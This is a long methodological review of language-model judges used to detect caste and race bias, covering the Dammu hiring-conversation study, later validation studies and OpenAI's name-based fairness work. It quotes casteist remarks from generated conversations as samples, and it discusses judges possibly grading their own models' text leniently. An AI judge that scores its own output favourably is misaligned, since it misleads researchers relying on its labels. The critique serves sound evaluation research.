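Some of the examples are blunt. In the conversation that gave the paper its title, generated by the larger Llama 2 model, a colleague doubts that a Dalit doctor would fit in because "these Dalits can be so uncultured". In another Llama 2 conversation, a speaker warns that hiring a Dalit doctor could damage the hospital's "spiritual atmosphere". The judge labelled this a symbolic threat.

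Other examples are much milder. To show the judge what a score of 1 for competence threat looks like, the team wrote a sample in which the colleagues want to ask a past employer about the applicant's performance. It counts as a threat because the colleagues became suspicious only after learning his group. In a sample for disparagement, offering the applicant extra training scores a 1. These readings are defensible in context, but employers routinely check references and offer training. Once the scores are converted to yes/no, a conversation with nothing worse than this still counts towards the published rates.

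### The experts and their labels

The gold labels cover 100 randomly chosen conversations, 50 about race and 50 about caste. Dammu, Hayoung Jung and Anjali Singh, the three experts who labelled them, also co-wrote the paper. The team avoided crowd workers because earlier research had found their work unreliable, many of them use language models to do it, and reading such material can be distressing.

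All three experts had helped to define the seven harms and write the annotation guidelines, and Dammu and Jung also designed the judge's prompts. The test therefore shows how well the judge reproduces the reading of the people who wrote its instructions. Their lived experience qualifies them to recognise an insult about caste or race, but an outside expert with similar experience might label some conversations differently. Dammu and colleagues accept that the annotators' backgrounds may have left blind spots, and say that the annotators followed the written guidelines strictly to limit the effect of personal opinion. This makes the labels more consistent but can't correct a blind spot in the guidelines.

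The experts scored each conversation on seven harms. All three agreed on 63.3% of the 700 labels, and at least two agreed on 94%, which left about 42 to settle by discussion.

Krippendorff's alpha for all the labels together was 0.717. Alpha for individual harms ranged from 0.459 for realistic threat to 0.835 for opportunity harm, with an average of 0.66. The overall figure is probably higher than this average because pooling the labels also counts the experts' agreement that some harms are more common than others.

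By Krippendorff's cut-offs, only opportunity harm is reliable enough for firm conclusions. Categorization threat, symbolic threat and disparagement are reliable enough for tentative ones, while morality, competence and realistic threat fall below the minimum. This ordering makes sense because a reader can usually see whether the applicant's chances have fallen, whereas identifying realistic threat requires guessing what the colleagues are afraid of losing. Alpha also tends to be lower for rare labels, and the experts found morality and realistic threats in only about a fifth of the sample.

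The team defends its labels by citing lower alphas from earlier work, such as 0.48 among 55 raters of toxicity and 0.42 among five raters of offensive Reddit threads. The comparison is only mildly reassuring, because those raters worked with different texts and definitions and had not written the definitions themselves.

### The search for a prompt

The paper reports 31 prompts for GPT-4-Turbo (version 1106, from November 2023), but many entries in its results table appear to be the same graded output converted to yes/no labels, so the number of distinct prompts is probably closer to 20.

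Putting all seven harms in one prompt made by far the biggest difference. With worked examples, the expert persona and a low temperature (which reduces randomness), the single prompt had an average accuracy of 0.85 across the seven harms after conversion to yes/no. Seven separate prompts with the same features averaged 0.69. The team had worried that such a long prompt would overcomplicate the task.

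The other features mattered less. Adding worked examples raised average accuracy from 0.83 to 0.85. Asking for a grade and then converting it to yes or no was about three points more accurate than asking for yes or no directly. Describing the model as "a social science expert" well versed in the relevant theories, rather than "a helpful assistant", added less than two points. Temperature made a difference of less than one point, well within the noise for 100 conversations.

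However, average accuracy understates the value of the worked examples. The team reports accuracy and two versions of the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, but not precision or recall themselves. With only 100 conversations, few combinations of hits and errors fit the published scores, so the approximate counts can be worked out. Three of the prompts compare as follows on morality threat, which the experts flagged in about 19 conversations.

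| Prompt, morality threat | Accuracy | Found, of about 19 flagged by the experts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven harms, no examples | 0.82 | 5 | 4 |
| All seven harms, with examples | 0.87 | 14 | 8 |
| This harm alone, with examples | 0.71 | 12 | 22 |

Worked examples raised recall from about 26% to 74%, but raised accuracy by only five points. Without examples, accuracy was almost the same as the 81% a judge would have scored by always answering "no". With no examples and the default persona, the judge found 5 of the 19 cases of this harm when asked to rate on a scale, but only about 2 when asked for yes or no. A scale probably helps because the judge can give a doubtful remark a 1 without having to decide whether it deserves a "yes".

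The last row suggests why separate prompts did badly. When the prompt covered only morality threat, the judge flagged 34 conversations, almost twice as many as the experts did. It may have labelled any hostile remark as morality threat because that was the only harm it was asked about. When the prompt included all seven definitions, it could label a remark about values as symbolic threat instead.

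The chosen prompt's accuracy ranged from 0.76 for disparagement to 0.93 for categorization threat. Choosing the prompt on the test conversations probably inflated these figures by only a percentage point or two, since a similar prompt with an extra example of each harm had almost exactly the same average accuracy. Dammu and colleagues defend the sample size by noting that other studies had also used 100 items, but they don't discuss using the same sample to choose the prompt and to measure its accuracy. Choosing the prompt on one half of the sample and testing it on the other would have avoided this problem without new labels, though the margins of error would have been wider.

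### What the conversion to yes/no hides

The published accuracy applies only to the yes/no labels. On the original scale, the same prompt matched the experts far less often.

| Harm | Alpha among experts | Accuracy, 0 to 3 scale | Accuracy, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorization threat | 0.715 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Morality threat | 0.544 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Competence threat | 0.609 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
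| Realistic threat | 0.459 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Symbolic threat | 0.783 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Disparagement | 0.689 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Opportunity harm | 0.835 | 0.54 | 0.85 |

For opportunity harm, the judge matched the experts' exact score in 54 conversations and their yes/no label in 85. In the 31 conversations where only the yes/no label matched, both found harm but graded it differently. The published scores imply that both found opportunity harm in at most about 51 conversations, so their grades differed in at least three out of five of these. Converting scores to yes/no labels discards little information for morality threat because most of its labels are zero.

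This is a good reason to publish yes/no rates, as the team's main analysis does. But the paper also says that models express "more extreme views" about caste than about race, and an appendix supports this by noting that the gap between the two is more striking on the graded scale. That may well be true, though the evidence is weaker than the evidence about rates because the judge is much worse at measuring the severity of a harm than at detecting it.

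### Agreement with each expert

To compare the judge with individual experts, the team calculated Cohen's kappa on the yes/no labels for every pair of experts and for the judge paired with each expert. The next table shows the mean kappa of the three pairs in each group.

| Harm | Expert with expert | Expert with GPT-4-Turbo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorization threat | 0.63 | 0.71 | +0.07 |
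| Morality threat | 0.52 | 0.44 | −0.08 |
| Competence threat | 0.53 | 0.57 | +0.04 |
| Realistic threat | 0.46 | 0.50 | +0.04 |
| Symbolic threat | 0.74 | 0.65 | −0.08 |
| Disparagement | 0.60 | 0.54 | −0.05 |
| Opportunity harm | 0.79 | 0.67 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.58 | −0.03 |

This comparison is like for like because it sets single raters against single raters. The judge agreed with the experts almost as well as they agreed with one another, and somewhat better on three harms. A single kappa from 100 conversations has a margin of error of about 0.14 or more, so an average gap of 0.03 is very weak evidence about which is better. The prompt search also gave the judge a slight advantage over the experts.

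The judge fell furthest behind on opportunity harm, where the experts agreed most. When experts disagree about a label, the judge can differ from any one of them and still be reasonable. That is less likely when the experts mostly agree, so the gap on opportunity harm probably reflects real mistakes.

Dammu and colleagues make a stronger argument from the same kappas. They say that using GPT-4-Turbo is "well-justified" because, on every harm, one of the experts agreed with it more than with other experts. To support this, they highlight the highest kappa between GPT-4-Turbo and an expert, and the lowest kappa between two experts. The first is higher on all seven harms, for example 0.528 against 0.500 for morality threat.

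Comparing the judge's best result with the experts' worst makes this an easy test to pass. If the judge's three kappas and the experts' three were in random order, the judge's highest would beat the experts' lowest 19 times out of 20. The opposite comparison is just as unfair, and in it the judge's lowest kappa is below the experts' highest on all seven harms.

Whether the claim holds also depends on how one reads "other experts". If it means that at least one expert agreed with GPT-4-Turbo more than with either colleague, the claim holds for only three harms: categorization, competence and realistic threat. For the other four, every expert agreed more with at least one colleague than with GPT-4-Turbo.

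A fairer test is to replace each expert in turn with the judge. Averaged over the seven harms, the third expert's kappa with the other two was 0.57, and the judge's was 0.60. The judge did worse as a replacement for the first expert (0.57 against 0.62) and the second (0.59 against 0.63). On this evidence, it resembles a fourth annotator about as good as the third. That is a respectable result for a 2023 model, but more modest than the team implies.

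### A judge that stays the same

As a safeguard against OpenAI's updates, the team trained an open model, Vicuna-13b-16K, to imitate its judge. Anyone who keeps a copy of the resulting weights can apply the same judge years later. SocialCompUW offers the weights on its *CHAST* page on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, under a licence that allows free reuse.

GPT-4-Turbo labelled the 1,820 conversations that the experts had not labelled. The team then trained Vicuna on 1,300 of these and kept 520 for testing. It used a much shorter training prompt without worked examples, so that Vicuna would learn from the labels to do the task for which GPT-4-Turbo had needed a long prompt. It used the 100 conversations annotated by experts only to choose GPT-4-Turbo's prompt and to test both judges, although the University of Washington's article says that the team trained a model on them.

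Vicuna's accuracy against the experts ranged from 0.76 to 0.87 and averaged 0.82, compared with 0.85 for GPT-4-Turbo. Dammu and colleagues call this "comparable performance", but the difference in kappa was larger. Vicuna's average kappa with individual experts was 0.52, compared with 0.58 for GPT-4-Turbo. Its kappa fell to 0.33 on morality threat and 0.37 on realistic threat. On symbolic threat it was 0.47, compared with 0.65 for GPT-4-Turbo. Vicuna did slightly better than GPT-4-Turbo, its teacher model, on disparagement and opportunity harm.

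Vicuna's accuracy on morality threat was 0.84, three points below GPT-4-Turbo's, but the published scores imply that it found about 9 of the 19 conversations the experts flagged, while GPT-4-Turbo found 14. Vicuna also failed the team's own comparison on three of the seven harms, which is informative because the comparison is so lenient that passing it proves little.

Training the judge on GPT-4-Turbo's labels keeps it from changing, but also passes on GPT-4-Turbo's mistakes. The team reports that the two judges give similar results on the 520 test conversations. This shows that the imitation worked, but it isn't independent evidence that either judge is right.

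### What the judge found

GPT-4-Turbo flagged at least one of the seven harms in 68.85% of the caste conversations and 47.81% of the race conversations. There were 960 of each, so the overall rate was 58%. The University of Washington's article gives the overall rate as 48%, which is the figure for race.

Each of the six open models produced harm in conversations about both race and caste, and significantly more on caste for at least five of the seven harms. The two Llama 2 models and the larger Vicuna produced significantly more on caste for all seven. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced no harm in its race conversations, but significantly more categorization threat, symbolic threat and opportunity harm in its caste conversations. GPT-4-Turbo produced hardly any harm on either subject.

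The team tested all 56 combinations of model and harm for a difference between caste and race, and 41 were significant at the 5% level. With so many tests, some significant results are likely by chance, but 36 would remain significant even after a strict correction for multiple testing. Competence threat had the fewest significant differences, appearing in only three of the eight models.

Five of the models also produced more harmful content about Dalit doctors, nurses and teachers than about Dalit software developers. Dammu and colleagues link this to the age of the occupations, since software development is only a few decades old. But it is the only new job of the four, so any other difference between it and the other three could explain the pattern equally well. For instance, doctors, nurses and teachers work closely with patients or children, and ideas about purity and contact are central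 to prejudice against Dalits.

The experts' labels tested the seven harms separately, but the headline rates count conversations with at least one of them, so small error rates can add up. If a judge wrongly flagged each harm in 5% of harmless conversations, and the errors were independent, it would find at least one harm in 30% of them. But the judge found none of the harms in GPT-3.5-Turbo's 120 race conversations, so it seldom flags plainly harmless text. Many of its false alarms are probably in conversations that contain another of the harms, where they don't affect the headline rate.

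Every published accuracy figure and kappa combines the caste and race conversations, so the judge could be better at recognising one prejudice than the other without the figures showing it. If the judge missed subtle remarks about caste, the true gap between caste and race would be larger than the published one, and if it treated any mention of caste as suspicious, the true gap would be smaller. Errors alone seem unlikely to produce a gap of 21 points, particularly one that appears in all six open models. The expert labels already include 50 conversations of each kind, so reporting agreement separately would have been an easy, though rough, check.

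The result for GPT-4-Turbo is less secure because the model judged its own conversations. It wrote 240 of the 1,920 and found almost no harm in them. They may have been harmless, as GPT-4-Turbo was the most capable of the eight target models, and the paper's example of a 0 is one of its conversations, in which a colleague praises the applicant's background in teaching science. But a judge may also be lenient towards text that resembles its own, or may miss the same undertones when reading that it missed when writing.

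The study can't separate these explanations. A random sample of 100 would contain only about 12 conversations by GPT-4-Turbo, and the team doesn't report agreement on them separately. The Vicuna judge also rated GPT-4-Turbo's conversations as safe, but it had learned from GPT-4-Turbo's labels. Dammu and colleagues don't mention this overlap among their limitations. Having the experts read another 50 of GPT-4-Turbo's conversations would have helped to decide between the explanations. The ranking of the other seven models doesn't depend on which is correct.

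### Comparison with toxicity classifiers

The team also ran three older tools on the conversations, but the tools detected very little. Perspective API, a widely used classifier from Google, estimates the probability that a text is toxic, insulting, threatening and so on. Its documentation recommends sending texts that score above 0.3 to a human moderator. The average toxicity score was 0.13 for the caste conversations and 0.11 for the race conversations. The averages for "identity attack", the category closest to the subject of the study, were 0.11 and 0.09. Most conversations scored below 0.3 in every category.

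Detoxify, an open-source classifier, gave average scores of 0.00 in all its categories. ConvoKit, which rates politeness from 0 (rude) to 1 (polite), gave both sets of conversations an average of 0.55, slightly more polite than neutral.

MBZUAI's *The challenge of culture and bias in LLMs* suggests that the lack of profanity explains much of this. The team counted the most frequent words in the excerpts that GPT-4-Turbo had flagged and found no swear words or threats among them. In the caste conversations, the excerpts it had flagged as realistic threats featured "lower", "reputation", "risk" and "tradition", which could appear in any business meeting.

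A company that relied on Perspective API at the recommended threshold would have missed most of the conversations in which GPT-4-Turbo found harm. However, the averages cover both harmful and harmless conversations, and the team measured accuracy against the expert labels only for the two judges, not for the classifiers. Perspective API might still give harmful conversations slightly higher scores than harmless ones, in which case a lower threshold would catch more of them. Scoring the 100 expert-labelled conversations would show whether it does. A lower threshold is less likely to help Detoxify, because nearly all its scores are close to zero.

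## Agreement in later validation studies, 2024 to 2026

In the hiring study, GPT-4-Turbo's kappa with individual experts averaged 0.58 for one prompt and one kind of conversation. Between 2024 and 2026, other teams tested different judges on different material and found agreement ranging from near-perfect to little better than chance.

Two of these teams judged chatbot replies in dialogues about a stereotype. *FairMT-Bench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) built five-turn dialogues around stereotypes and insults from existing datasets. The user's side is mostly scripted and pushes the chatbot towards the biased view, and GPT-4 judges whether the last reply agrees with that view. Hida and colleagues took their stereotypes from *FairMT-Bench* and based their judging prompt partly on it, but their simulated user has no script and avoids stating the stereotype outright.

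The other studies judged different kinds of text. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models for nine kinds of bias, including caste, and used a judge for the three tasks with open-ended answers. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended an earlier benchmark of hate speech written by language models, using a judge in place of human annotators. *BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) labelled reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots in Chile give different advice to users with different names. Its judges rated how technical and helpful the advice was, and did not have to recognise bias.

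In the table, a dash means that the study sets no human-human figure beside its judge's results.

| Study | Judge model | What it labelled | Items | Human labels | Human-human agreement | Human-judge agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | Last reply of a dialogue: biased or not | About 975 (inferred from the scores) | Three undergraduates | – | Accuracy 0.957, recall 0.965, precision 0.916 |
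| Hida and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4o-mini | Each reply in a dialogue: biased or not | 125 | Three authors | AC1 0.76 | AC1 0.70 |
| Kumar and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.4-mini | Sentence completions, role assignments, short comparisons: stereotype or not | 150 | Two authors | Kappa 0.87 | Kappa 0.79 |
| Becker and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5-mini | The earlier benchmark's texts: hate, not hate, or refusal | 7,838 | The benchmark's original labels | – | 86.4% raw agreement |
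| Becker and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5-mini | Newly generated texts, same labels | 900 | New manual labels | – | 87.6% raw agreement |
| Ramineni and colleagues, 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Reasoning traces: eight behaviours, each present or absent | 100 | Two authors | Kappa 0.82 to 1.00, on 12 pilot traces | Kappa 0.07 to 0.84 |
| Abeliuk and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite; DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Advice: technicality; helpfulness, from 1 to 5 | 198 | Four authors, one outsider | Spearman 0.31; 0.15 | Spearman 0.56; 0.42 |

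The measures in the last column can't be compared directly, but some can be converted to kappa. Based on the published rates, Fan and colleagues' judge has a kappa of about 0.91, and Becker and colleagues' judge has a kappa of about 0.73 on the original texts and 0.79 on the new ones. Hida and colleagues report a kappa of only 0.31 for their judge, in an appendix.

### Judges that flag more than people do

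In FairMT-Bench, GPT-4 missed very few of the replies that annotators flagged as biased. It flagged 5% more replies than they did overall, and more in four of the six types of dialogue. The gap was widest in dialogues where GPT-4 also played the user and tried to mislead the chatbot. The annotators found bias in about 7% of these dialogues, and GPT-4 in about 16%. GPT-4 flagged every case the annotators did, but they found no bias in three in five of the cases it flagged.

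In the dialogues on which GPT-4 and the annotators disagreed, Fan and colleagues found that the annotators tended to accept replies that explained a stereotype by circumstances, such as a group's history, or that added a fair-sounding caveat to a biased answer. GPT-4 labeled any attempt to link a group with a stereotype as biased, whatever the reason given, which the team describes as a tendency toward over-protection.

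The paper's own example makes this description hard to accept. A user suggests that Jewish people are more likely to be greedy, and the chatbot says yes, citing historical factors, then adds that this is a generalization and that individuals differ. GPT-4 and the annotators were both told to decide whether the reply agrees with the stereotype. It does, so GPT-4 seems to have followed the instruction better than the annotators did.

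Other replies of this type could be harmless. For example, a chatbot that says women do more housework because employers pay them less is attributing the pattern to circumstances, and a judge that flags the reply is probably wrong. Both kinds of disagreement count as judge errors in the precision figure, so GPT-4's true false-alarm rate could be lower than the published one.

The extended HateBench shows the same tendency on a larger scale. On the original texts, GPT-5-mini labelled 748 items as hate that people had labelled as not hate, and made the opposite error on 270. It also mistook 29 hateful texts for refusals. Overall, it found about 12% more hate than the original annotators, and about 17% more on the new texts. Judge models do not always lean this way, since GPT-4 in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* found much less harm than the human annotators did.

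Many of GPT-5-mini's false alarms were on texts by OPT, an old and fairly weak model. GPT-5-mini and people disagreed on 36% of OPT's new texts, mostly because GPT-5-mini labeled texts as hateful when people did not. Becker and colleagues note that the smaller models sometimes wrote nonsense, and that prompts designed to get around safety training produced swearing even in texts that attacked nobody. They describe this as a problem for hate speech detectors, but it may also have caused errors by their judge.

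Agreement also varied by target group. GPT-5-mini's F1 score on the original texts was 0.96 for hate against Christians and 0.92 for hate against men, but 0.75 for Asian people, 0.76 for Black people and 0.77 for non-binary people. F1 tends to be lower where hate is rarer, which may account for part of the difference. Even so, a team that used the model to compare the amount of hate directed at these groups would get less accurate measurements for some of them.

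### What an AC1 of 0.70 contained

AC1 and kappa differ so much in Hida and colleagues' study because both the judge and the annotators flagged few replies. The appendix also reports raw agreement, and the three scores together nearly determine the underlying counts. The judge and the annotators' majority both flagged 10 of the 125 replies and disagreed on another 26. The scores don't determine exactly how many of those 26 were flagged by the judge and how many by the majority, but the judge must have found between 36% and 56% of the replies that the majority called biased. Its precision lies in the same range.

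Agreement among the annotators was also low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.35. Each flagged about 20 replies on average, but the published scores imply that all three flagged the same reply at most five times. The three annotators had co-written the study and used the same guidelines as the judge, so they are unlikely to have disagreed because they misunderstood the definition. More probably, the replies were mild enough that careful readers could reasonably disagree about them.

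Hida and colleagues call this a moderate level of consistency and take it as support for using the judge. That conclusion is reasonable for the "not biased" labels, which make up most of the data, but generous for the "biased" labels, which are used to calculate the published bias rates.

The kappa of 0.31 is also very uncertain because the sample is small. For 125 replies, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 0.24 either way. The true margin is probably wider, because the replies come from only 25 dialogues, and the five replies in each dialogue all concern one stereotype.

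### Agreement after reading the judge's reasons

In the second phase of the same study, each annotator went back to the replies they had labelled differently from the judge. They saw the judge's label and its written reason, then decided whether the label was acceptable. Agreement between the annotators' majority and the judge rose from 79% to 97%, and kappa from 0.31 to 0.91. About four of the 26 disagreements remained.

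This can't count as independent agreement. Nobody re-examined the replies on which annotator and judge had agreed at first, so revisions could raise the agreement score but not lower it. The annotators were also asked only whether the judge's label was acceptable, which made agreement easier. An annotator can find both "biased" and "not biased" acceptable for a borderline reply, and would then count as agreeing with whichever label the judge gave.

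The judge's stated reasons can also influence annotators, because language models write fluent justifications and a reader who has just seen one is no longer judging the reply alone. Suppose a judge labelled replies by tossing a coin and then wrote a plausible reason for each label. It would disagree with people half the time at first, but if they accepted its disputed labels as often as these annotators did, agreement would rise to about 92%. People would presumably accept fewer labels from such a judge, but the study has no comparison that shows how many fewer. It could have included one by showing annotators an equally fluent reason for the opposite label on a random half of the disputed replies.

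Agreement among the annotators also rose, from a Fleiss' kappa of 0.35 to 0.68, probably because all three were moving towards the same set of labels. Hida and colleagues warn readers not to treat the second phase as a measure of independent agreement, and use it instead to describe the disputed cases. The results suggest that many of those cases have more than one reasonable label, although deference to the judge would produce similar numbers.

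The kappa of 0.91 that Kumar and colleagues cite for their stereotype labels calls for similar caution. Two authors reviewed 200 existing labels, half of which came from tasks where the prompt's wording fixes the stereotyped answer in advance and no judge is involved. The judge's agreement with the annotators is the 0.79 in the table, which comes from 150 responses that the annotators labelled independently.

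### Narrow questions and open ones

Ramineni and colleagues provide the best evidence that the question a judge is asked matters, because they used the same judge, traces and annotators for all eight labels. The traces came from two Qwen3 models answering BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions in which a stereotype suggests one of the wrong answers. The last column gives the kappa between the two annotators on 12 pilot traces, before they revised the definitions.

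| Behaviour in the trace | Judge's accuracy | Judge's kappa | Annotators' first kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses outside knowledge about a demographic group | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Makes an unsupported assumption about a group | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Overthinks | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Reflects on the purpose of the question | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Acknowledges possible bias | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
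| Uses other outside knowledge about the topic | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Missing logic | 0.49 | 0.18 | – |
| Unresolved | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

The judge did best at labeling whether a trace brings in a claim about poor people or Muslims that the question did not contain, which a reader can nearly check against the text. It did badly on missing logic, where its accuracy was no better than chance. Its two best labels were also the two on which the annotators agreed before any discussion. Twelve traces are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the pattern makes sense, since a definition that two people read differently gives the judge little guidance.

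Some of the differences in kappa are due to how rare the labels were. The judge was right 84% of the time on both group assumptions and acknowledging bias, but its kappa was 0.65 for group assumptions and 0.46 for acknowledging bias, the rarer label. For outside knowledge about the topic, a fairly common label, kappa was 0.30 because the judge got more than a third of the traces wrong.

The team dropped the two labels with kappas below 0.3. This is sensible, but it affects comparisons with other studies because it raises the average kappa from 0.47 over all eight labels to 0.59 over the remaining six. The annotators' nearly perfect agreement is less impressive than it looks, because they reached it on the same 12 traces they had used to revise the definitions.

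The team also chose test traces that mostly ended in a wrong answer, whereas the two Qwen3 models got fewer than 10% of all the BBQ questions wrong. Behaviours linked to wrong answers are probably rarer in the full set of about 250,000 traces, so the judge's kappa is probably lower there than in the test.

Kumar and colleagues also asked fairly narrow questions. In one task, a model invents two people from different groups and gives one the lower-status job, and the judge has to say who got it. The kappa for the stereotype label was 0.82 on that task, 0.79 on sentence completions and 0.76 on short written comparisons, where the judge scored tone and framing. With 50 responses per task, each figure has a margin of about 0.17, so the differences could easily be chance, though their order is consistent with narrow questions being easier. The team also ran the judge twice on 200 responses with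 its randomness set to zero, and 6% of its stereotype labels changed, mostly for comparisons close to the cut-off.

They conclude that judge quality is not a significant source of error. That may be right for most of the seven models, but the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, was also one of the models under test. It labelled 57% of its own sentence completions as stereotyped, compared with 87% to 99% for the other six models. On a fill-in-the-blank task that the team scored by matching text, GPT-5.4-mini chose the stereotyped answer over 99% of the time, much like the rest.

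As with GPT-4-Turbo in the hiring study, this could be a real difference, or GPT-5.4-mini could be judging its own text leniently. The distinction matters because one of the study's main results is a gap of 43 percentage points between GPT-5.4-mini's scores on a decision task and on sentence completions. The team also scored the decision task by text matching. The validation sample was balanced across models, so it would have contained only about seven of GPT-5.4-mini's sentence completions, too few to tell which explanation is right.

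Safety classifiers with fixed categories are a poor substitute for a judge model given a specific question. Fan and colleagues also ran Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, on their dialogues. In the dialogues that replace the group's name with pronouns, GPT-4 flagged 32% of ChatGPT's answers to stereotypes as biased, while Llama Guard flagged 0.55%. In Nikeghbal, Kargaran and Diesner's *CoBia* (2025), a specialised risk classifier reached a kappa of only 0.10 with human annotators.

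### Judges that rate advice or choose between conversations

Abeliuk and colleagues measured bias without asking judges to identify it. They sent chatbots identical requests for advice under names that Chileans associate with high or low social status, had judges rate the answers with the names removed, and compared the two groups' average ratings. An overly strict judge has little effect on this comparison because it is equally strict with both groups. Random errors are much more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one. However, the method only detects unequal treatment in the qualities the judge rates.

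The judges' ratings had a Spearman correlation with the average human rating of 0.56 for technicality and 0.42 for helpfulness. (A Spearman correlation compares rank orders and is 1 when two raters rank the answers identically.) The annotators' ratings correlated less with one another, at 0.31 and 0.15. Abeliuk and colleagues suggest that averaging three human ratings favours the judge, much as a majority vote does.

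Averaging the human ratings only partly explains why the judge agreed with annotators more than they agreed with each other. The standard correction for averaging implies that the judge's correlation with a single annotator is about 0.41 for technicality and 0.28 for helpfulness, still above the correlations between annotators. A consistent rater can agree with inconsistent raters more than they agree with each other. The team also tried more than one judge and reported the best one for each quality, which will have raised the correlations slightly. The main problem is that annotators agreed too weakly on helpfulness for their ratings to be a good standard for any judge. The validation covers only answers from GPT-4o mini, although the study also tested two Qwen models.

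The weakest agreement comes from a task unrelated to harm. In *Simple Agents, Biased Judges* (Samanta, Shohan and colleagues, 2026), people and judge models compared pairs of simulated group conversations and chose which was more natural, more engaging or better overall. Over 319 comparisons, kappa was about 0.11 between people and judge models and 0.29 among people. A companion paper by the same team, *Style over Substance*, reports kappas of 0.11 to 0.17 for judges that include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash.

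The language model judges almost never declared a tie, and they favored long-winded speakers who sounded like an AI assistant. Adding one such speaker to a conversation was enough to make the judges favor it. They still favored GPT-style conversations after the researchers shuffled the lines.

A kappa of 0.11 for preferences is little direct evidence of how well the same models would recognise a demeaning remark, because a judge can be given a definition of bias but has to interpret "more natural" for itself. The shuffling test is more worrying for bias research, because covert harm can depend on order, as it did when the colleagues in the hiring study asked about references only after learning the applicant's group. Running a bias judge on shuffled conversations would be a simple way to test whether it detects the change in order.

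### What could explain the spread

The lowest kappa for bias is partly due to rare labels. If the judge and the annotators in Hida and colleagues' study had each flagged half the replies, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 79% raw agreement would have given a Cohen's kappa of about 0.58 instead of 0.31. That would close a little under half of the gap to FairMT-Bench's 0.91. The rest of the gap comes from the difference in raw agreement, 79% against 96%.

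A narrower rubric can't explain that remaining difference, though it seems to matter within BIASTRACE. The two dialogue studies used similar definitions of bias, and both told the judge and the annotators exactly which stereotype to look for.

The difficulty of judging the replies may be a better explanation. Scripted provocation leads many chatbots to refuse, and a refusal is easy to recognize as unbiased. When Hida and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, it refused at least once in 63% of the FairMT-Bench dialogues but in only 1% of their own. The extended HateBench, which used the same judge and rubric for every model, supports this explanation. GPT-5-mini matched the human labels on every sampled text from GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, which refused more than 80% of the requests, but on only 64% of the texts from OPT.

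FairMT-Bench also told its annotators to ignore any sentence or phrase that was difficult to label. If this removed the borderline replies from the sample, it removed the ones on which the judge and the annotators would have disagreed most. GPT-4 Turbo is also a larger model than GPT-4o-mini. Because the two studies differ in all these respects, their data can't show how much each one contributes to the difference in agreement. Running both judges on both sets of replies would separate the effect of the judge's strength from that of the replies' difficulty.

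Agreement was not consistently higher when authors served as annotators, even though people who wrote a definition tend to apply it in the same way. The highest kappa comes from undergraduates who were not authors, and the lowest of the bias results comes from three authors. Abeliuk and colleagues tested this directly and found that their outside annotator agreed with the authors at least as well as the authors agreed among themselves. They had only one outsider, who rated technicality and helpfulness, so the result is weak evidence about authors who label bias.

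The students who annotated FairMT-Bench had good English and several discussions with the researchers, but the study does not mention any research training in bias or lived experience of it. Its 0.91 therefore measures agreement with careful lay readers, and the example about greed suggests that they missed things an expert would have caught.

The samples are small, but the spread is too wide to be explained by chance alone. The kappa of 0.31 (±0.24) is well below the 0.79 (± about 0.10) that Kumar and colleagues found, even allowing for both margins of error.

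These results can't show whether judges have improved from one generation to the next, because each study used different material. The oldest judge has the highest kappa. *Eudaimonia* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing recent judges on the same conversations, though its subject is chatbots that encourage emotional dependence or pretend to be human. The study tested 26 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both from September 2026, with the older Claude Opus 4.6 as judge. Replacing that judge with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro left the ranking of the models almost unchanged, with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.96, but this comparison would not reveal any errors the three judges share.

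## Judge labels on real chatbot traffic

The validation studies of 2024 to 2026 relied mostly on prompts that researchers had written or selected, so they can't show how often a chatbot's ordinary users receive biased answers. OpenAI has the data needed to measure this, and Robinson, Gu-Lemberg and colleagues at the company (2024) applied a judge model to millions of real ChatGPT requests. Their study, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

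First-person fairness means fairness towards the person using the chatbot, who might get a different answer because of her name. In the hiring study by Dammu and colleagues, the bias was instead against an applicant whom two other people discussed. ChatGPT often has the user's name because people include it when they ask for help with an email or a CV, and the chatbot can store it for later conversations.

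The researchers had a model write new answers to the first message of a real chat, changing only the user's name. GPT-4o, the judge, then compared the answers. The researchers call it a "language model research assistant" because it also described how the answers differed.

Privacy was a major reason for using a judge. GPT-4o read the private chats and reported only general patterns, so the researchers didn't have to see the chats. In the hiring study, experts could have labelled more conversations if they had had more time, but OpenAI's team had ruled out expert labelling of private chats and had to test the judge on other material.

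### Why one pair of answers proves nothing

In one published example, a user asks for five simple projects for "ECE", which can mean electrical and computer engineering or early childhood education. If the chatbot suggests circuits to a user with a man's name and finger painting to a user with a woman's name, it appears to have guessed the meaning from the name.

GPT-4o is given the request and the two answers, labelled A and B, but is not told who received which. It chooses one of three options: giving A to a woman and B to a man would be a harmful stereotype, giving B to a woman and A to a man would be one, or neither would.

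A chatbot can answer the same request differently each time. Suppose it ignores names and picks each meaning of "ECE" half the time. In 25% of pairs, the woman will get early childhood education and the man engineering, purely by chance. A judge that labels these pairs as stereotyped is correct, but the pairs are not evidence that the name affected the answers.

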